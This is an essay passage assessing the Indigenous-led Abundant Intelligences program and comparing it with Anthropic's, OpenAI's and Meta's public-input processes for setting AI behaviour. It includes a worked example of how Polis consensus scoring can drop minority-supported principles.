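Abundant Intelligences promises six outcomes by the end of the grant. The table compares them with what the program and its partners have made public. A gap may only mean that a pod has not published yet, and the program still has more than two years to run.

| Promised outcome | Visible by October 2026 | Not yet visible |
|---|---|---|
| New hybrid methods | The six-phase method, published in 2024 | An account of a project that went through all six phases |
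| Indigenous pictures of AI's future | An exhibition by the Lethbridge pod | A set of such pictures that engineers have used as a specification |
| Indigenous-centred design guidelines | Only the 2020 guidelines, which came before the program | Guidelines from the pods |
| AI systems built with those guidelines | Prototypes from Mila's course, which had no such guidelines to follow | A working system from a pod |
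| A network of communities, scholars and AI researchers | Four pods, annual meetings and the gathering at Mila | The communities' own assessment of it |
| Many more Indigenous people with AI training | New staff, and a plan for a summer school | Numbers of people the program has trained |

The exhibition, *Abundant Memory: Relational Intelligence*, ran at the University of Lethbridge's gallery and included nine Indigenous artists from the pod, according to The Gentle Light's brief news summary, *Hess Gallery shows an Indigenous-led exploration of AI*. Such work belongs to the Imaginaries axis, so its timing roughly fits the schedule.

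The schedule is a weaker excuse for the lack of prototypes than it seems, because the program promised to build systems using the new guidelines. The guidelines therefore have to exist before the last two years begin in March 2027. If they are late, the pods will either build without them or write them afterwards to fit what they have built.

The training figures would be the easiest gap to fill. The Eastern Door reports that the Concordia team had grown to six people, with plans for ten, and that the pods had hired about a dozen more. Those are jobs on the project, not the "significant increase" in trained Indigenous people that the program promised. Mila's course does train people, but the program can hardly count another institution's graduates as its own.

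Lewis and colleagues expected that the results might fall short, but wrote that the work would still leave a network of relationships, more diverse people and ideas in AI research, more trained Indigenous people, and experimental ways to govern data. Most of this could happen even if Indigenous knowledge never changed how any model worked. Canada might consider that a good return on its money, but it would leave the central claim of the 2024 article unproven. It would help to look for these benefits and for evidence of that claim separately in the final report in 2029.

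### Public money and community control

Abundant Intelligences depends on the Canadian state, and its members have reason to dislike that dependence. At Mila, the federal minister for AI, Evan Solomon, acknowledged "scar tissue" between the government and Indigenous communities over data. Mick Elliott, a doctoral candidate and Mila fellow, gave him braided sweetgrass, a sacred herb, and told him that it came with a great weight and responsibility towards Indigenous people. In the terms of the Honolulu workshops, the gift began a relationship in which the minister has duties, though it doesn't bind his department to anything.

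The funding has clear advantages. It lasts six years, far longer than most technology investors would wait for a prototype, and it paid for a year of hiring and policy-writing that no customer would have funded. Indigenous people lead the program and make up most of the team. There is no sign that the government has tried to steer the program's conclusions, and Lewis and colleagues used the funding to publish a fierce attack on the AI industry that Canada is trying to build up.

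A shift towards universities is a more realistic worry than interference from the minister. When Canada announced the grant, the team had 37 co-investigators and collaborators from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organisations. By 2024 it had 48, at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations. The definitions may have changed between the two counts, which could explain part of the fall in community organisations. But the shift is to be expected, because universities can administer large grants and employ researchers, and academics need publications, whereas a language school or a tribal farm has other work to do and few people to spare for meetings.

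Control over the budget would probably do more for the communities than another seat on a board. If a community organisation held a share of the grant, it could hire its own engineer, or decide after two years to spend the money on recording elders instead. It can now refuse to share its knowledge with a project, which is a real power, but the university keeps the money for salaries.

The first tools may reach communities shortly before the funding stops in February 2029, because the Intelligences axis gets most of its attention in the last two years and the method puts a tool into everyday use only in its final phase. A speech model or a soil map needs servers, repairs and technical support. Lewis and colleagues write that a community has to work out who will look after its AI, and they treat training local people as part of the answer, but they don't say who would pay those people after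 2029.

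## How developer-run public-input exercises differ

Abundant Intelligences is spending six years with a few communities, while AI developers have asked large numbers of people for a few minutes or a weekend of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published enough about their exercises to compare them with the Honolulu workshops.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked American adults to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique for training a language model to follow a written list of principles, or constitution. The researchers trained one model on the public's list and another on the list Anthropic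 already used for Claude. They kept everything else the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the lists.

They produced the public's list in five steps:

1. A survey company recruited a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers kept only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted spam.
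2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements in Polis, an online discussion tool. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own.
3. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for how well both groups liked it.
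5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged those that overlapped and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the average per statement, and each person cast about 38. The final list has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and about half the ideas appear in both. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the two lists side by side. The public's list emphasises objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's does, and its principles more often describe good behaviour than forbid bad behaviour.

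The two models scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large gap for disability. It matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by two to three percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. They saw a barely significant difference on a second score, but the paper calls it "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is hard to know which model they preferred.

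Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. Their finding of lower bias still stands, and none of the other exercises discussed here measured anything similar. The public's model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported that it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

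OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for teams to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report within about five months of the announcement. OpenAI offered eight sample questions, such as whether assistants should give medical advice, and let applicants write their own. OpenAI said the results were not meant to be binding, "at least for now".

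The Honolulu workshops, with 35 participants, would not have qualified for OpenAI's programme. OpenAI preferred processes that could expand online rather than in-person meetings, though it acknowledged that something would be lost. Teams also had to release any code or other intellectual property under an open-source licence. That condition alone might have kept away Jones, the Māori broadcaster who distrusted open-source sharing with outsiders.

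Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for OpenAI's grants, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Several of the ten winners ran into problems the workshop organisers would have recognised. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than others. A team from the Philippine news site Rappler could not easily transcribe what participants said because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on them only once. One winner, Ubuntu-AI, built a platform that pays African artists when they contribute their designs to machine learning.

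OpenAI then set up a team to bring public input into its models. By 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August it published the results of a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own languages. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

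To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched those of participants, who didn't read the Spec, about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

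The 80 per cent figure is a weak measure of public approval. OpenAI supplied both the answers and the model that interpreted the Spec, and that model had already been trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI admits this, and says it never asked participants afterwards whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It did, however, adopt some of the changes in the Spec, which governs products people use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists the work among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

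### Meta's weekends with Stanford

Meta's exercises give participants more time. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on chatbots that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran for the company over a weekend in October 2023. It drew 1,545 people, with 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Meta chose the countries, and its products have many users in all four. Another 1,108 people filled in the same surveys without joining the discussions, so the researchers could tell whether deliberation had changed participants' views.

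Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals, on matters such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations, seem human, or serve as romantic partners. They discussed the proposals in small groups by video, on a platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted people who hadn't talked. Each group also agreed on questions for expert panels.

The report calls the samples highly representative and the results generalisable to each country. That is a strong claim, because fewer than one in ten of the roughly 16,000 people the polling firm first interviewed attended the event. The firm adjusted the results for factors such as age and education, but it could not fully correct for differences between people who would agree to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who would not.

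Meta held another forum in October 2024 on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users) should personalise what they do and interact with people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In November 2025 it joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft for an event with 503 people in the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a summary updated in March 2026, reports that participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about medicine and money. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval first.

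The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announces another forum for 2026, with more companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes plans to turn its Global Dialogues, an international series of surveys on AI, into permanent infrastructure the same year. Meta and Cohere are among the organisations that have used the findings.

### Stage by stage

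The table compares one exercise from each company with the 2019 workshops.

| Stage | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 | Honolulu, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Researchers, though participants can add statements | OpenAI, which picks the prompts | Meta and Stanford | Indigenous organisers, then the participants |
| Who takes part, and on what standing | 1,002 Americans, as a sample | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, as individuals | 1,545 people, as samples of four countries | 35 invited people, most of them Indigenous, with ties to particular peoples but no mandate |
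| What people share first | Short instructions and example statements | Prompts, each with four answers | Briefings, then experts' answers | A ceremony and an agreement about what may leave the room |
| How views are combined | Votes, scored across two groups | Rankings, which researchers and software turn into proposals | Ratings before and after discussion | Talk, sorting and shared drafting |
| Whose interests can count | Those that participants raise and a chatbot's answers can serve | Those the prompts bring up | Mostly chatbot users | People, descendants, land, animals and materials |
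| Who controls the record | The researchers, who published the votes | OpenAI, which published the data | Stanford and Meta, which published a report | The participants |
| What the result binds | An experimental model | Nothing until OpenAI accepts it | Nothing | Nothing |

All the developers' questions assume that the chatbot will exist. In the experiment with Anthropic, participants could at least write their own statements, but the moderators removed any that a list of principles couldn't put into effect. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way of reporting anything. They would probably also have removed a statement about where the chips came from, and "nobody should build this" cannot be reworded to begin with "Choose the response that". OpenAI limited its grants to the behaviour of models because it could test such changes directly.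 It acknowledged that the public might also have a say on economic effects and who benefits.

Participants in the Honolulu workshops could ask about the mining behind an AI system, or whether to build the system at all. Kite's protocol begins long before any chatbot answers a question. But participants rarely questioned whether to build, so they mainly gained a wider idea of how to build.

Survey participants are members of a sample, so one 40-year-old woman from Ohio can replace another. Huang and colleagues identified each participant only by a random number. The workshop participants in Honolulu were not replaceable in this way, because they came with obligations to particular relatives and places. Only Stanford's report claims to speak for whole countries. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly so that nobody could claim that the participants spoke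 for one, and the workshop participants included much the same disclaimer in the position paper.

Anthropic's filter excluded anyone who wasn't already reading and talking about AI, and the Honolulu organisers looked for people who worked with technology. As a result, neither group included many people who had ignored the subject.

Meta gave its participants the most preparation, and their views shifted over the weekend. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain and from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States. This result suits Meta, and an event about how to improve chatbots encourages people to think chatbots are worth improving. But an advisory committee had checked the materials, and participants in both countries also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data, so they were not simply absorbing a favourable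 message about AI.

Unlike a briefing, the ʻawa ceremony and the rules on recordings settled how people would treat one another and what would happen to their words before the substantive discussion began. This would be hard to do for 1,545 strangers on video calls, but a developer could easily copy the second part by letting participants see and correct what it intends to publish about their views.

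### A vote about a river

Voting allows a thousand people to contribute to one list, but the way votes are added up affects whose values survive. Polis uses a score called *group-aware consensus*, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains. The software divides voters into groups with similar opinions. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the groups' results. With two groups the score is:

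(agree₁ + 1) / (votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1) / (votes₂ + 2)

Adding one to the numerator and two to the denominator gives a group with no votes a value of one half and avoids dividing by zero. The score is the product of the group values, so a low value in any group lowers it.

In a hypothetical exercise, 1,000 people vote on three statements about a chatbot. A group of 100, many of whom live along a river, tends to vote together, and the other 900 form a second group.

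| Statement | Agree, of 100 | Agree, of 900 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should remind people of their duties to the river | 90 | 400 | 49% | 0.40 |
| The AI should be polite | 95 | 855 | 95% | 0.89 |
| The AI should treat rivers as there for people to use | 30 | 855 | 88.5% | 0.29 |

The first statement, on duties to the river, gets 91/102 (0.89) in the small group and 401/902 (0.44) in the large one, which multiply to 0.40. Politeness gets 0.94 in one group and 0.95 in the other, so it scores 0.89. The lowest score that Huang and colleagues accepted was 0.723, so the constitution would include politeness but leave out the duties to the river, though nine in ten of the people nearest the river wanted them. To pass, the river statement would have needed about 730 of the large group's 900 votes.

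The third statement also fails, even though almost nine in ten voters support it, because the small group opposes it. The score was designed to work this way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Anthropic's process as a kind of majority rule, which is only half right, because a small group can block a statement but needs most other people to agree before it can add one. The resulting list is likely to contain principles that hardly anyone opposes, such as politeness, and the model would have no principle about rivers.

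The protection also depends on the software finding the group. Polis groups participants by how they vote, not by people or place, and Huang and colleagues got only two groups. Native people are about 2 per cent of the population of the United States, so a sample of 1,002 would contain roughly 20, too few to form one of the two groups and probably scattered across both. Nobody can check this, because the survey company did not track race. If the software had put all 1,000 voters in the invented case into a single group, the river statement would have scored 0.49 and still failed.

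Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement in the constitution but giving lower-scoring ones less weight in training. The river statement would then count slightly less than half as much as the one about politeness. That seems fairer to the 100, but a model that followed a duty only some of the time would confuse people. The method would also include the statement that rivers are there for people to use.

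The workshops' approach implies that holding the vote is itself a mistake if the 100 belong to a people with its own protocol for that river. But the 900 may drink the same water, and so have a stake too. Somebody also has to choose the default behavior of a general chatbot used everywhere. The seven guidelines give little help with that choice, while a vote at least produces an answer that a company can use right away.

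The actual results suggest that the invented case is plausible. Three of the 21 opening statements were that AI should respect non-Western perspectives, that it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and that it should address historical injustices. None of them is among the public's 75 principles, presumably because they scored too low. Anthropic's own constitution contains four principles about not offending or harming people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. So a broad sample of Americans produced a list with less about cultural minorities than the company's own, though the public's list does include a call for acceptance of people of all races and religions. An Indigenous community might reasonably prefer the company's version and still not regard either list as its own.

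### Animals, ecosystems and future generations

The published statements and questions leave out nearly everything that Kite and Brown wrote about. Neither the 21 opening statements nor the 75 public principles mention animals, plants, land, water or any other part of the natural world, and neither do the few rejected statements that Huang and colleagues print as examples. Someone may have suggested a principle about animals that was rejected but not printed, which readers can check in the public data.

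The public principles cover future generations no better. The closest one is to choose the response "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity". Anthropic's constitution goes slightly further, with a principle about long-run risk to humanity. Both concern human survival, but neither addresses what condition the world should be in when descendants inherit it. In Honolulu, by contrast, Lewis wanted people to ask whether a device would be there for relatives seven generations away.

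OpenAI's eight sample questions for the 2023 grants cover personalisation, public figures, professional advice, emotional support, identifying people in images, diversity in images, cultural differences and forbidden content. Stanford's report on the 2023 forum is organised around twelve questions, all about chatbots and their users. The forum on AI agents asked how people should use agents and where they would find them valuable.

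The public may care about animals and rivers, but people who see a screen headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" will think about conversations, and few will think of wildlife. The organisers also had a defensible reason for keeping to the subject, since a list of principles for a chatbot can't restore a salt flat. But a chatbot's answers do affect animals and rivers when a farmer asks about drainage or an official asks for help with a plan for a dam. A developer could easily add one or two statements about this to the opening set, for example that the AI should mention harm to wildlife when it gives advice about land. The vote would then measure public support for them.

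The contrast is sharper in the few principles about the AI's own place among people. Under one of the public's principles, responses should show that AI "is being used as a tool". Under another, AIs should act as "humanity's helpers" and as assistants to all human beings. Neither includes the gratitude and obligations that came with the *skabe*, the helper discussed in Honolulu. Anthropic's constitution even contains a principle favoring the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user".

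That principle rightly aims to stop a product from making lonely people depend on it. Participants at Carlson and Worrell's yarning circles, who worried about false relationships with machines, would probably have approved. It is the better rule for a company that wants to keep its customers' trust. The working group's claim that developers are always building relationships is more about what the company owes the people whose words, land and labour went into the system, which no instruction about the tone of an answer can cover.

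### Who keeps the record, and what follows from it

The developers have been more open with their data than the workshops were. The Honolulu record leaves out the discussion, while Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code that produced the constitution, so outsiders can test their choices. OpenAI also released its dataset, and Stanford publishes long reports with results for each country.

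There are sound reasons for this difference on both sides. Publication lets outsiders check a powerful company's account of what the public told it. The workshops had no such company to monitor, and anyone who downloaded a public file of elders' stories could have used it as training data. But publishing data doesn't in itself give participants control. OpenAI's participants did not check the proposals drawn from their rankings, while everyone in Honolulu could review the position paper before it came out.

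None of these processes binds a developer. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes its forum as a complement to advice from experts and others. OpenAI's reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy and products already in development, and the company says that proposals to change its highest-level rules are less likely to succeed. These limits are sensible, partly because participants judged single answers and could not see, for instance, whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Still, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided what to do, so the public acted more like a focus group than like voters.

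The position paper is even less binding. Anthropic and OpenAI own their models, so they can adopt the public suggestions they like, as happened with the principle on disability rights and some of the changes to the Model Spec. The workshop participants could change only their own projects, though they could also refuse to give a developer their recordings.

### Breadth, depth and effect

With a fixed budget, it is difficult to consult many people, hear a lot from each of them, and act on what they say. Anthropic's experiment reached 1,002 people and produced a measurable change, but each person contributed about 38 clicks and perhaps a sentence. Huang and colleagues say that discussion between participants might have produced a more considered result. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants in Meta's forum did hold discussions, and in total they probably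 deliberated for far more hours than the Honolulu group. But they were discussing proposals that someone else had written, and Meta has not said clearly what it changed as a result.

The workshops went into the most depth with each participant but involved the fewest people. During the residency, for example, the makers of Hua Kiʻi learned that an app with Hawaiian words could still be English underneath. A survey would not have found that, because respondents don't build what they are asked about. Developers can estimate how many Americans agree with the results of their exercises, but nobody knows how many Hawaiians, Māori or Lakota people agree with the workshops' conclusions.

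Asking more people helps when a question concerns everyone, but when it concerns a particular people's obligations, asking the right people matters more than asking many. A thousand people can show what a country thinks about politeness, but asking a hundred thousand would not make the river statement pass, because the share who live near the river would be the same.

People's answers depend a great deal on the role a question gives them. At the 2025 forum, participants in both the United States and India wanted agents adapted to their culture, but preferred an agent to ask about it rather than infer it from their location. The makers of Hua Kiʻi, by contrast, planned for the app to choose the language from the phone's location. People who answer as users want to choose their own settings, while people who think as guests accept that their hosts have already chosen some of them. Both seem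 right, since a visitor to Honolulu would reasonably want to read a bus timetable in English and still learn whose land the bus was crossing.

A community could also borrow the developers' tools. Huang and colleagues say that whoever runs their method must specify which public it is for, and they recommend more explanation and adjustments to local customs where people have little experience of AI. A tribal nation could define the public as its own members, write the opening statements with its knowledge keepers, and vote in its own language. It would have to decide whether an elder's vote counts the same as a teenager's. It might prefer to use the vote to collect ideas and leave decisions to the people who hold authority over each subject, as in the working group's idea of protocol. Members could also vote on whether to have the system at all, if that option were included among the statements.

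The nation would then need a model to train, which would involve the developers again. OpenAI says that future work could define several sets of defaults with different values, instead of one for everyone. That is close to what Lewis imagined in *Quartet*. For this to mean much, the community would have to write its own defaults and be able to withdraw them, and the company would have to accept a rule it hadn't approved. The published processes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't yet include a way to do that.
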